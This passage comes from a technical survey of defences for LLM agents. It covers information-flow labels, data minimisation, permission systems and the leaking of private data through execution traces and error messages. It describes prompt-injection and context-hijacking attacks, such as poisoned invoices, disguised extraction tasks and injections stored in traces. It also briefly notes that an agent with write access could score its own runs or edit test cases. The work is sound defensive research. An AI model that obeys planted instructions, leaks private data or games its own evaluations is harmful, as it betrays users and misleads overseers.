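Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, therefore measure how often an agent needs a person's approval. They count the approvals in successfully completed tasks, and also report the share of tasks an agent completes with no approvals. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, adds three features to FIDES.

PRUDENTIA tells the planning model about the labels and policies so it can avoid calls that would fail. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make next. The model can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

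On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed, in total | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

The approval counts are averages over five runs of the benchmark. Even the simplest label checks removed a third of the approvals without reducing the number of tasks the agent could complete, because many consequential actions complied with the policies.

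With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8. The paper claims that PRUDENTIA completes at least as many tasks as its rivals, but here it completed slightly fewer than FIDES, 73.2 per cent against 75.7. Kolluri and colleagues found that without these protections, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, completed more tasks than the reasoning models, but it handled the variables less well.

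They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a browser. The agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit while an attacker's text was on the page. Depending on the model and the site, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. It also usually completed more tasks than the basic agent, because the injected text didn't distract it. These tasks are unusually well suited to hiding tool results, since an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

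No real users took part in either test. The researchers counted calls that failed a check and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and reject the attacks. They left out failed tasks. In most of those, the agent repeatedly attempted forbidden actions, so a real user would probably see more requests than the researchers counted.

Endorsement also makes each decision riskier. A user who endorses the whole email has one chance to notice a problem in the to-do list, instead of the ten they would have if they approved each action separately. If they miss an instruction planted in the email, it then counts as trusted. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent shortcut for confidential data. Whether the agent should release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the researchers preferred to ask the user about each call.

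### Agents that persist across requests: SPA

FIDES and CaMeL deal with one request at a time, but many agents keep results for later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details, and the invoice lists an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice. The payment goes to the attacker even if the agent follows the user's request exactly and the invoice contains no planted instruction.

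Their system, SPA, stores Monday's result in separate parts. The planning model sees a description of the result, such as its format and purpose, but not the value itself. The value keeps its label when a later plan retrieves it, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday.

Like CaMeL, SPA writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. It checks the labels through the whole plan before running it, and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. SPA also labels decisions. If a plan sends an email only when a confidential value exceeds some limit, the email gets the confidential label, even if its text doesn't mention the value. The label accounts for what someone could infer about the value from the email being sent, a kind of inference that FIDES permits.

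Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. They also split each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests so that later requests would depend on stored results.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
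| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the one-request test, the checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 runs, and the share of completed tasks fell by 24 percentage points. Planning before reading any untrusted text seems to have provided most of the protection. In the test with several requests, with the checks on, AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

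The checks may still be useful, because AgentDojo's attacks mainly plant instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark hardly tests attacks that lie dormant in stored data, such as the false account number on the invoice. Labels matter most against such attacks, because the plan itself is correct.

Hiding stored values from the planning model lowered the completion rate much less than the label checks did. With the checks off, letting the model read the values raised the rate only from 62.5 to 65.9 per cent. With the checks on and the values hidden, later plans still retrieved a stored result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where an earlier request had saved one.

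SPA's losses came mostly from legitimate plans that used outside data in an important action. For example, genuine and fraudulent invoices both come from outside the company, so a strict integrity rule blocks both payments. The system needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a list of suppliers' accounts that an employee has checked.

### When labels spread

The most common objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until the agent can do very little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. In Microsoft Agent Framework, one untrusted bug report in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it.

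The main reply is to hide text in variables. The AgentDojo results support this, since FIDES with the checks on completed more tasks than the basic agent in every environment except travel. Hiding text helps less when the agent has to read it to decide what to do. Microsoft is also considering labels for individual messages, and labels that weaken when the harness shortens a long conversation. Weakening labels needs care, because a summary of an untrusted message can repeat an instruction planted in it.

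Labels spread quickly because a model's output must inherit the label of everything the model read. A one-word answer takes on the label of a hundred-page context even if it depends on a single sentence. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then has the model produce the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the other messages are no longer in the model's context.

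*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes other research directions, such as measuring how removing one input changes the output, or studying the model's internal workings. These methods would produce estimates. A system that relied on them would let the agent do more work, but it would lose the certainty that distinguishes label checks from a filter that estimates whether a text is malicious.

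Another objection is that people must write the labels and policies correctly. Girrens and Wang note that a wrong policy can reject safe work or let an attack through. They consider this a greater problem for CaMeL because its guarantees depend on a separately written policy for each tool instead of one uniform rule. Ntousakis names manual labelling as the main limitation of SAMOS. In Microsoft Agent Framework, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection without warning.

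Software could do some of this work. Ntousakis suggests inferring labels from a tool's source code and behaviour, and Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that digital signatures could justify more trust in some sources, such as documentation from a known publisher. A signature proves only where a document came from, so a signed document can still be wrong or contain an injection.

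Kolluri and colleagues point out that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's judgement. Even with perfect labels, an agent could misread the returns policy and refund the wrong order while using only trusted data and sending it only to permitted readers.

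## Choosing the fields a task needs: AirGapAgent, PrivacyChecker and GAAP

Label rules rely on a list of who may read each piece of data, but the right readers can change with the task. The refund agent can reasonably send a carrier the customer's email address if the carrier has to collect the damaged parcel, but the carrier doesn't need the address if the agent is only requesting proof of delivery. AirGapAgent and PrivacyChecker use a language model to decide which data to share for a task. GAAP uses code to enforce permissions that the user has given.

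### Contextual integrity

All three systems deal with a question that Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, tries to answer. The theory treats privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its setting, so the same fact can be fine to share in one setting and wrong to share in another. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, describe each flow by five parameters, which apply to two fields of the refund order as follows:

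| Parameter | Customer's email | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The refund agent | The refund agent |
| Recipient | The parcel carrier | The employee who approves refunds |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | Contact detail | Estimate of risk |
| Condition of transfer | Only to arrange the collection | Only to decide on this refund |

Both flows seem appropriate, but changing one parameter can make either inappropriate. The carrier shouldn't receive the email address if it may use the address for advertising. The shop wouldn't want its agent to tell the customer the fraud score, even though the score is about the customer.

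The theory doesn't supply the norms. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) call defining these norms an open problem and instead use a short instruction, such as to share the information necessary to achieve the goal. A model then has to interpret that instruction for each field.

### AirGapAgent: selecting data before the conversation

AirGapAgent is an early design from Google for personal agents that deal with outsiders, for example to book a table or a doctor's appointment. The researchers were concerned about what they call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation that would justify a disclosure. Some models accepted the researchers' example, in which the outsider interrupts a restaurant booking to announce an alien invasion and says that the user must reveal their age to save Earth.

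AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user states the task before any contact with the outsider.
2. A model called the minimiser reads the task and the user's whole profile, and selects the fields the task needs.
3. A second model talks to the outsider and has access only to the selected fields.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the agent can refer the request to the user.

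The outsider's messages never reach the minimiser. An attacker can still deceive the second model, but it can reveal only what the minimiser selected.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on 20 invented user profiles with 26 fields each, and on eight tasks. The ordinary agent had the full profile and an instruction to protect it. These results are from an easier subset of fields and tasks:

| Model | Agent | Appropriate questions answered | Private data protected | Protected under attack |
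|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Ordinary | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

The first two result columns are for questions without an attack. With Gemini Ultra, the extra protection lowered the share of useful answers by about ten percentage points, because the minimiser sometimes left out a field the task needed.

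The paper's headline figure of 97 per cent protection comes from this easier subset. Across all 26 fields and eight tasks, AirGapAgent protected 93.2 per cent of private data under attack in multiple-choice questions and 84.2 per cent when the agent answered in its own words. Withholding a field doesn't always hide it, since a model can often infer a person's name from their email address.

The minimiser also needs a precise description of the task. When it had only a broad area to work from, such as health or scheduling, average protection fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent, even without an attack. A refund agent told only to "help with orders" would have the same problem.

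All these models are old, and the test was simple. The attacker could ask only one question. Gemini Ultra also labelled what was appropriate to share, which favoured the agent that used the same model. One label allowed a job applicant's agent to disclose holiday preferences, on the grounds that the employer might need them to schedule shifts.

Later surveys describe problems that the design leaves unsolved. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) notes that AirGapAgent works on fixed, synthetic profiles and has no formal limit on what can leak over several rounds. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) says that the minimiser's basic job, determining what data a task described in ordinary language requires, remains a challenge.

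*GapLeak* (2026), a study of web agents, argues that AirGapAgent and similar designs limit what an agent is authorised to use but still let it reach other sources. An agent that lacks a fact may search those sources, and a manipulated website can then lead it to disclose what it found. AirGapAgent's second model had access only to the selected data, so the objection seems to apply less to the original design than to agents with tools. If the refund agent received two fields from a minimiser but could still call `get_order`, it could fetch the other five.

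The shop would also have to change AirGapAgent so that the minimiser takes its task from the shop's own description of a refund, never from the customer's message. AirGapAgent is designed for a trusted user, but the shop's agent talks to customers, who may be the attackers.

### PrivacyChecker: judging each disclosure

PrivacyChecker, by researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, intervenes later, when the agent is about to send something. Wang and colleagues had found that a model that correctly identified sensitive information 98 per cent of the time when asked about it still leaked private details in 33 per cent of cases when it had to act. Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

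PrivacyChecker makes the agent consider privacy explicitly:

1. The model lists every flow of information that the task implies, with the five parameters of contextual integrity.
2. For each flow, it answers yes or no to whether sharing is appropriate, and gives a short reason.
3. It writes the final message without the information it rejected, or with a vaguer version. A developer can add guidelines for this step, such as legal rules.

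In one of the researchers' examples, a company asks for documents by email. The agent's first reply includes the user's résumé and Social Security number. After the check, it sends the résumé without the number.

The main test used 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent has already gathered information and must take a final action. In the "before" condition, the agent had a general instruction to be discreet. A separate model scored helpfulness from 0 to 3.

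| Model | Leaks before | Leaks after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 | 2.63 |

In the paper's tests of eight models, the reduction ranged from 39 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 80 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and every model became slightly less helpful. The paper nevertheless claims a reduction of over 75 per cent across diverse models with no loss of performance.

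Wang and colleagues read all 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked. In 18, the model had identified the flow but wrongly approved it. In 11, it had correctly rejected the flow but included the information anyway. In three, it missed the flow, and the other four came from problems with the automatic scoring. The 11 cases show the weakness of having one model both make the decision and carry it out.

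The researchers also ran 150 of the cases with working tools for Gmail and Notion, an app for shared notes and documents. OpenAI's o3 leaked in 26.3 per cent of these cases without PrivacyChecker and in 5.3 to 8.7 per cent with it. The rate was lowest when the agent had to call a separate checking tool before sending an email, but the differences between setups were small. When the agents used three tools and communicated with each other, PrivacyChecker reduced leaks only from 28.6 to 16.7 per cent. The remaining leaks often occurred because the model had missed a flow or described it ambiguously.

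Developers can also try to train this judgement into the model. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes instructing models to reason about which details a task needs, then using reinforcement learning to reward completed tasks and penalise inappropriate disclosures. For Mistral-7B, the instruction alone reduced leaks from 47.9 to 28.8 per cent but lowered helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17. Reinforcement learning then raised helpfulness to 1.84, with leaks at 31.1 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, neither method reduced leaks.

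### Withholding a field and editing a message

AirGapAgent withholds data from the model that talks to outsiders, while PrivacyChecker lets the model read everything and then edits what it sends. With PrivacyChecker, the fraud score would enter the refund agent's context, so a later message could reveal it. The separate checking tool also reads the score, because it receives the draft and the record of earlier steps.

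Editing has an advantage when nobody can predict what the task will need. An agent answering a complaint may have to read a long correspondence before it can tell which two sentences matter. A minimiser that works only from the task would have to guess which sentences to keep.

### GAAP: permissions enforced in a plan

GAAP also withholds private values from the model, but it lets the user decide on each disclosure. Stanley, Verma and colleagues designed it for personal assistants (*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, 2026). The model writes a plan in a small programming language, and GAAP runs the plan and tracks the private data through it.

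Suppose the customer of order 4471 has a personal assistant that asks the shop for the refund. In simplified form, the plan could look like this:

```text
1  access_data("email_address")
       result carries the tag: email_address

2  shop.request_refund(order = "4471", email = result of 1)
       would disclose: email_address to the shop
       permission on file?  if not, ask the user

3  print("The refund request has been sent.")
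```

The model receives the entry's name, `email_address`, but not the address itself. GAAP inserts the value when it runs step 2, much as a credential proxy inserts a key. It first checks whether the user has allowed this item to go to this recipient. If it has no stored answer, it asks the user and can save the reply for later tasks.

Some tasks require the model to read a result before it can continue. The plan can then send selected results back to the model, which writes a new plan. GAAP treats the company hosting the model as another outside recipient, so sending these results also requires permission. Every call in the new plan inherits the tags of the data the model has read.

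GAAP also records which items each service has received. In one example, the agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in. Later, the user asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because the airline has the passport number, its confirmation might contain it, so GAAP checks whether the friend may receive the number.

### What GAAP guarantees

GAAP guarantees that an attacker can learn only the private data that the user has authorised for recipients the attacker controls. This holds even if the attacker also controls the model's output and some outside services. When GAAP refuses a call, the plan receives a tagged error and continues, so the refusal can't be used to leak information.

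The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Users must keep private data out of their prompts, because GAAP treats prompts as public.
- Someone must describe each tool correctly, including who receives its inputs and which of them it may return. Without a description, GAAP assumes that a service may return everything it has ever received.
- Users must understand the permission requests, since GAAP will carry out a disclosure they approve by mistake.

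GAAP protects only confidentiality. An injection could still make the agent buy the wrong item, provided that the purchase disclosed nothing without permission.

Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five did against an agent that needed a second model's approval for its tool calls. The researchers answered the permission requests themselves, so the test doesn't show how often real users would approve a bad request. They also didn't run the attacks against FIDES or CaMeL.

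GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent, but performed 10 per cent worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more unexpected steps. The researchers assumed the user approved every disclosure, so these results measure only the effect of working through plans. In one failure, the agent's plan ruled out repeating a purchase, but the shop then asked for a one-time code and a second attempt.

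GAAP is also slow and expensive. The two benchmarks cost $80.78 to run with GAAP and $28.25 without it, and an average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Over 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it didn't remember earlier answers. But 80 of these tasks were variations on the other 20, so a person with more varied requests would probably see more questions.

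### Attacks that don't look like requests

A user who has to answer a question about every new recipient may prefer to let a model judge. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show how an outsider can mislead that judgement with ordinary-looking work. In their main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's psychiatric diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to learn it. Emily has three methods:

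- She creates a shared page and asks Jane to fill in her "professional notes".
- She lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the errors. The remaining entries reveal the truth, although the agent has written nothing.
- She tells the agent by email to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

The researchers first tried these attacks on an agent with a strict privacy prompt, which required it to get the data owner's consent before answering a request for information. The agent often didn't recognise the work as a request, so it didn't ask for consent. The three attacks extracted 52.2, 75.6 and 43.8 per cent of the sensitive items.

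Their own system, FlowSeal, checks every outgoing tool call in code. The user or a program first registers the sensitive records, with their owners and permitted recipients. When the agent tries to write or send something, FlowSeal allows it if the recipient is trusted and blocks it if the recipient is on a blocklist. For an unknown recipient, it gives the protected records and the proposed output to a separate model, which returns one word, `SAFE` or `BLOCKED`. The researchers don't let the model explain its answer because an explanation could reveal something about the records.

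With FlowSeal, the same attacks extracted 0.5, 2.3 and 2.2 per cent of the items. FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks. The best of five prompt-based defences completed 75.9 per cent, but the shared-page attack extracted 31.8 per cent of the items from it.

Most of FlowSeal's usefulness comes from the one-word check. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they instead allowed every unknown recipient, leaks in the shared-page attack rose to 24.9 per cent.

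Shim and colleagues also ran the deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where it extracted 34.7 per cent of the items under PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks from either system. In one run, Emily's page described the exchange as medical "treatment coordination", and PrivacyChecker accepted this as the condition of transfer. An attacker who can supply one of the five parameters can therefore make a bad disclosure look appropriate. The agent could also have ignored a refusal, because PrivacyChecker's verdict was only advisory.

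FlowSeal often withholds too much. In a further test where the data's owner would have agreed to the disclosure if asked, FlowSeal's agent delivered only 32.7 per cent of the requested items, compared with 61 to 86 per cent for the other defences. It also asked for consent less often.

FlowSeal's formal guarantee does not hold when the checking model wrongly answers `SAFE`. The guarantee also covers only registered records, and in one failure FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their tests. The checking model reads the proposed message, so text planted there might influence its answer.

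### Does the criticism of FIDES hold?

In FIDES, ordinary code checks the labels before each call. This doesn't match Shim and colleagues' claim that the language model performs all the policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to their attacks. Persuading the model that Emily's page is routine work wouldn't change the labels on Mark's diagnosis.

Other researchers describe FIDES differently too. *ToolMinimize* says FIDES makes allow-or-deny decisions from tracked labels. Stanley and colleagues say it offers guarantees about disclosure but needs correct trust labels and a trusted model. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, partly because they couldn't easily connect it to their benchmark.

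FIDES could still fail against Emily under a permissive policy such as Microsoft's sample for messages, which doesn't restrict readers in a trusted context. If Jane's company labelled Emily's messages as trusted, only the model's judgement would protect the diagnosis. The deletion attack is harder to stop, because the agent reveals the information through which entries it deletes. FIDES might block the deletions, but only if someone had written a policy for the deletion tool.

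FlowSeal uses a model to check messages where FIDES uses labels. This makes FlowSeal less certain but more flexible, because the model can pass a harmless message that FIDES would hold for review.

### Combining rules with a model's judgement

The four systems in this section divide the decision as follows:

| System | What decides | Does the agent's main model read private data? | Typical mistake |
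|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | A separate model that sees only the task and the data | Only the selected fields | Selects too much or too little |
| PrivacyChecker | A model that has read the whole exchange | Yes | Approves a bad disclosure, or ignores its own refusal |
| GAAP | The user's permissions | Only with permission | Follows a wrong tool description or a careless approval |
| FlowSeal | Lists of recipients, then a separate model | Yes | Misses a paraphrase, or withholds data the owner would share |

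Bagdasarian and colleagues prefer a model to fixed rules because nobody can write a rule for every combination of task and data, especially when the data is emails or images. A model can also recognise sensitive information that has no fixed form. *ToolMinimize* gives the example of "Memorial Sloan Kettering", a hospital name that implies the patient has cancer. Software that searches for personal details by pattern would miss it.

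Fixed rules are more practical when the data has a known structure. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) assigns each field to a class in advance and applies the classes before the data leaves storage. The method is crude, but the receiving system doesn't have to protect values it never receives. The refund order has seven fields, so an employee could classify all but the free-text staff note in a few minutes.

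Developers can use a model to judge each item of data without relying on it to enforce the result. In *Minim* (2026), one component scores how sensitive each item is and how much the task needs it, and a separate policy turns the scores into decisions. A company can make the policy stricter without retraining the model. The scores can still be wrong, but the agent can't approve a restriction and then fail to apply it, as DeepSeek-R1 did in those 11 cases.

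The shop could use a fixed allowlist to limit which fields its agent may ever read, and a minimiser to remove those the current task doesn't need. The allowlist would exclude the fraud score and include the customer's available credit, which matters only for an exchange. If the minimiser wrongly removed the credit field, the exchange would fail or go to an employee. If a customer pretended to want an exchange, the agent might see the available credit unnecessarily, but it still couldn't read the fraud score.

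## Execution traces: what is recorded and which agents can read it

The execution trace can still record a fraud score that is kept out of the refund agent's context. Operators need detailed traces to find out why a refund failed, and they can assign a second agent to investigate.

### What a trace contains

A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation with a start and an end. OpenAI's *Tracing* lists the spans that the company's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, creates by default. They cover agent runs, model calls, tool calls, handoffs between agents and safety checks. Other products attach evaluation scores and people's comments to the same record. For the refund agent, a trace could hold the following:

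| Field | Example | Private content? |
|---|---|---|
| Step names, times and token counts | `refund_order`, 1.2 seconds | Rarely |
| Metadata | User ID, session ID | Often identifies the customer |
| Prompts and replies | The customer's message | Yes |
| Tool arguments | A carrier query that includes an email address | Sometimes |
| Tool results | All seven fields of the order | Yes |
| Error text | A database row that the database rejected | Yes, and easy to overlook |
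| Printed output | A leftover debugging line that prints the whole order | Yes |
| Reviewer comments | "Third damage claim this year" | Yes |
| Evaluation scores | 0 out of 1 for solving the problem | Rarely in the number, often in the explanation |

One value can appear in several of these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a field for the chat history sent to the model, including earlier tool results. If the refund agent reads an email address in a tool result, the trace can store the address with the tool call and again with every later model call. A developer who masks the address only in the tool call record leaves the other copies readable.

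Where the shop filters the order also affects what the trace records. OpenAI's SDK stores what each tool function returns, so if the function drops the fraud score before returning, neither the model nor the trace receives it. OpenAI's *RunConfig* also describes an SDK hook that edits the model's input just before each model call. If the shop removes the score there, the model doesn't receive it, but the tool call's span would still hold all seven fields.

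### Recording defaults

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a default trace identifies the operation and the model's provider, and usually includes token counts and the class of any error. The model's input and output messages, the system instructions and the tool definitions are "Opt-In", so a trace includes them only if a developer asks for them. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* also advised against capturing potentially sensitive content by default.

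These conventions are still in development, and not all software that uses OpenTelemetry follows its defaults. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a package that connects OpenAI's SDK to OpenTelemetry, records prompts and completions unless the developer sets `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` to false, so developers have to check the package they install as well as the standard.

By default, OpenAI's SDK records traces that include the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls, and sends them to OpenAI's servers. In OpenAI's code on GitHub, the setting for sensitive data defaults to "true". If a developer turns this setting off, the SDK still records the spans but leaves out their inputs and outputs. Organisations whose agreement with OpenAI rules out data retention cannot use tracing.

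Users have reported gaps in these controls. In 2025, panilya reported in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools* that the setting did not cover an agent that another agent calls as a tool. OpenAI may have fixed this since. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a developer who had disabled tracing still found private data in the logs on OpenAI's dashboard, which are separate from the traces. In *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, another developer could not find a way to delete a trace that had recorded private data by mistake.

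LangSmith and Langfuse store traces for developers to inspect. LangChain's *Prevent logging of sensitive data in traces* describes separate LangSmith settings for hiding inputs, outputs and metadata. Metadata stays in the trace by default, so a developer who hides only inputs and outputs may still send user IDs. Langfuse lets developers define a function that masks data before the application sends it (Hassieb, 2024).

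Defaults can also change between versions. Sentry, a service that monitors software for errors, used to record only metadata from AI agents unless developers enabled the collection of personal data. Sentry's *Data Privacy* now says that its agent integrations collect prompts, tool arguments and tool results by default. In Sentry's Python library, the default changed in version 3.0, so a team that upgrades without reading the release notes could start sending customers' messages to Sentry. One of Sentry's Python pages still describes model inputs and outputs as off by default, although it adds that some integrations attach tool data anyway.

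Gofannon, an Apache project for developing agents, captures everything an agent prints or logs. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* explains that this is useful in a development sandbox but could expose an API key or a customer's data to a wider audience. A single setting turns the capture off. To limit the risk further, Gofannon holds the trace in memory for one request and sends it to the user's browser without storing it on the server.

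InstructorPHP, a programming library, leaves private values out of its evaluation traces by default. In one example, an agent passes a fake customer token to a tool, which returns a fake secret. The "safe" trace contains a digest of each value, a short code calculated from it. The "full" trace, which developers have to request explicitly, contains both values. The example stops with an error if either value appears in the safe trace.

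Digests can show whether two runs used the same value without revealing it, if the software calculates them the same way each time. They protect short values poorly. For example, anyone who has an ordinary hash of a card's last four digits can find the digits by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

### How traces return to models

Companies that store traces now offer them to agents through MCP servers. *Langfuse MCP* (Bachem, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a fault in a live application, fetches details of the relevant steps, compares metrics and leaves comments for the team.

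On 18 May 2026, Langfuse's server had six tools, and Langfuse described it as a way to manage prompts. Eleven days later, it also had tools for reading traces, scores and comments. An agent connected in mid-May to edit prompts could then read customers' conversations with the same key. Langfuse's *MCP Server* recommends an allowlist in the client for teams that want only the read tools. An allowlist of the original six tools would also have kept the agent from using the new ones.

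Automated evaluation also exposes recorded data to models. A model that judges whether the refund agent handled a complaint well has to read the complaint, and perhaps the order too. Developers also turn failed runs into test cases, and both Langfuse and LangSmith let agents do this through MCP. A test case made from a real refund can include the customer's message, which every agent that later runs the test will read. The message may remain in the test dataset after someone deletes the trace.

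Agent memory also brings material from earlier work into new runs. Zep, which supplies agents with stored context, lets companies attach rules to each agent's API key, but only on its Enterprise plan. The rules determine which actions the key permits and which context the agent receives. Zep's *Agent access* recommends least privilege for each agent in a group.

A trace also preserves prompt injections. Suppose a customer writes a message telling its reader to change the shop's refund instructions. The refund agent has no tool for that, so the attack fails and the message goes into the trace. A debugging agent then reads the message through Langfuse, whose server provides both read and write tools by default, including one that can put a different version of a prompt into production. That tool's description says to do this only when the user explicitly asks, but this is just another instruction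 to the model. If the debugging agent only needs to find the fault, it should have only the read tools.

Write access can also make the evidence unreliable. An agent that can create scores could rate its own runs, and one that can edit test cases could change what counts as a correct answer.

### An agent's key and an operator's login

An agent that connects to LangSmith through LangChain's *LangSmith Remote MCP* has the permissions of the user whose account it uses. If an operator connects a debugging agent by signing in through the browser, the agent can therefore read every trace the operator can. An agent can also connect with an API key, which carries its owner's permissions only within the key's workspace.

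Administrators can narrow that access with policies. LangChain's *Attribute-based access control* explains that a policy can select projects by their tags, or traces within a project by the metadata on their first step. The shop could tag failed refunds and give a debugging account access only to those. LangChain treats reading projects and reading runs as separate permissions. LangChain also tells administrators to remove the general permission to read projects from the user's role, because a policy that adds access to one project does not remove access to the others.

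Langfuse gives people roles in an organisation or a project, but each API key belongs to a project. The Langfuse MCP server uses the API key, so an agent's access does not depend on the role of the person asking it a question.

By default, the tools return a compact summary of each step. The agent can ask for particular fields, or for all of them with `fields: ["*"]`. Langfuse recommends requesting full inputs and outputs only for the steps that need a closer look. This saves space in the context but doesn't limit what the agent can read, because the agent chooses the fields. The server also shortens each metadata value to 200 characters unless the agent asks for more, but that is still enough to hold an email address or a card number.

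| | LangSmith | Langfuse |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the agent's access | The permissions of the account or the key's owner | The key's project |
| Can the agent read full inputs and outputs? | Yes, if the account can | Yes, on request |
| Limit by project | Yes, by tag | Yes, with one key per project |
| Limit by run | Yes, by metadata on the trace's first step | The agent can filter by run, but the key covers the project |
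| Limit by field | The policies select projects and traces, not fields | The agent chooses the fields |

Neither arrangement lets the debugging agent see the order status without also seeing the fraud score from the same step. To allow that, the shop has to remove the score from the record or put its own filter between the agent and the service.

### Values in error text

Filters for tool results often overlook errors, because an error doesn't have the fields of a normal result. Suppose `refund_order` normally returns a refund number and a status. A colleague has already refunded €30 of order 4471 by phone, but the tool tries to refund the full €60. The database has a rule that refunds may not exceed the price, and it rejects the new row. PostgreSQL can quote the rejected row in such an error:

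```text
ERROR:   new row for relation "refunds" violates
         check constraint "total_within_price"
DETAIL:  Failing row contains (4471, 60.00, 30.00, 1881, 82).
```

The five values are the order number, the new refund, earlier refunds, the last four card digits and the fraud score. Of these, a normal result would have contained only the order number.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result with an error flag, and clients should give it to the model. A protocol error reports a fault in the request or the server, and clients can choose whether to give it to the model. MCP counts invalid input and failed API calls as execution errors, and unknown tools and "server errors" as protocol errors. A developer could plausibly report the rejected refund as either. If the tool passes on the database's message as an execution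 error, most clients will probably show the fraud score to the model. If it reports a server error instead, whether the model sees the error depends on the client.

Error text does help the model. In an example from the specification, a travel tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and adds the current date so that the model can choose a valid one. The shop's tool could likewise reply, "Refund refused: €30 of €60 already repaid," which tells the refund agent why the call failed and how much remains to be paid. The tool should write this message itself and send the database's own error text only to the operators' log.

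Rewriting errors later, in the harness, is less dependable. OpenAI's SDK has a setting for changing the tool errors that the model receives, but for the Python version OpenAI lists only one category of error, rejected approvals. The setting may not apply to the database error.

Settings that hide content from a trace may still let it record errors. When developers turn off printed output in Gofannon, the trace still includes the type, message and full traceback of each error. Apache says these remaining events do not leak the data an agent works with, but it discusses only whether a traceback might reveal a variable's value. The refund example contradicts Apache's claim, because the error message contains the private values. It is also unclear whether LangSmith's separate settings for inputs, outputs and metadata hide private values in errors. A developer can check by making a tool fail with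 a made-up card number in the error, then searching the stored trace for that number.

### Redaction at writing and at reading

If the application redacts a value from a trace before sending it, no later reader can recover the value from that trace, whatever key they hold. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking AI applications, passes every span through the developer's functions before exporting it. According to Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export*, the application then never transmits or stores the unredacted data in its traces. The model and tools still receive the unredacted data.

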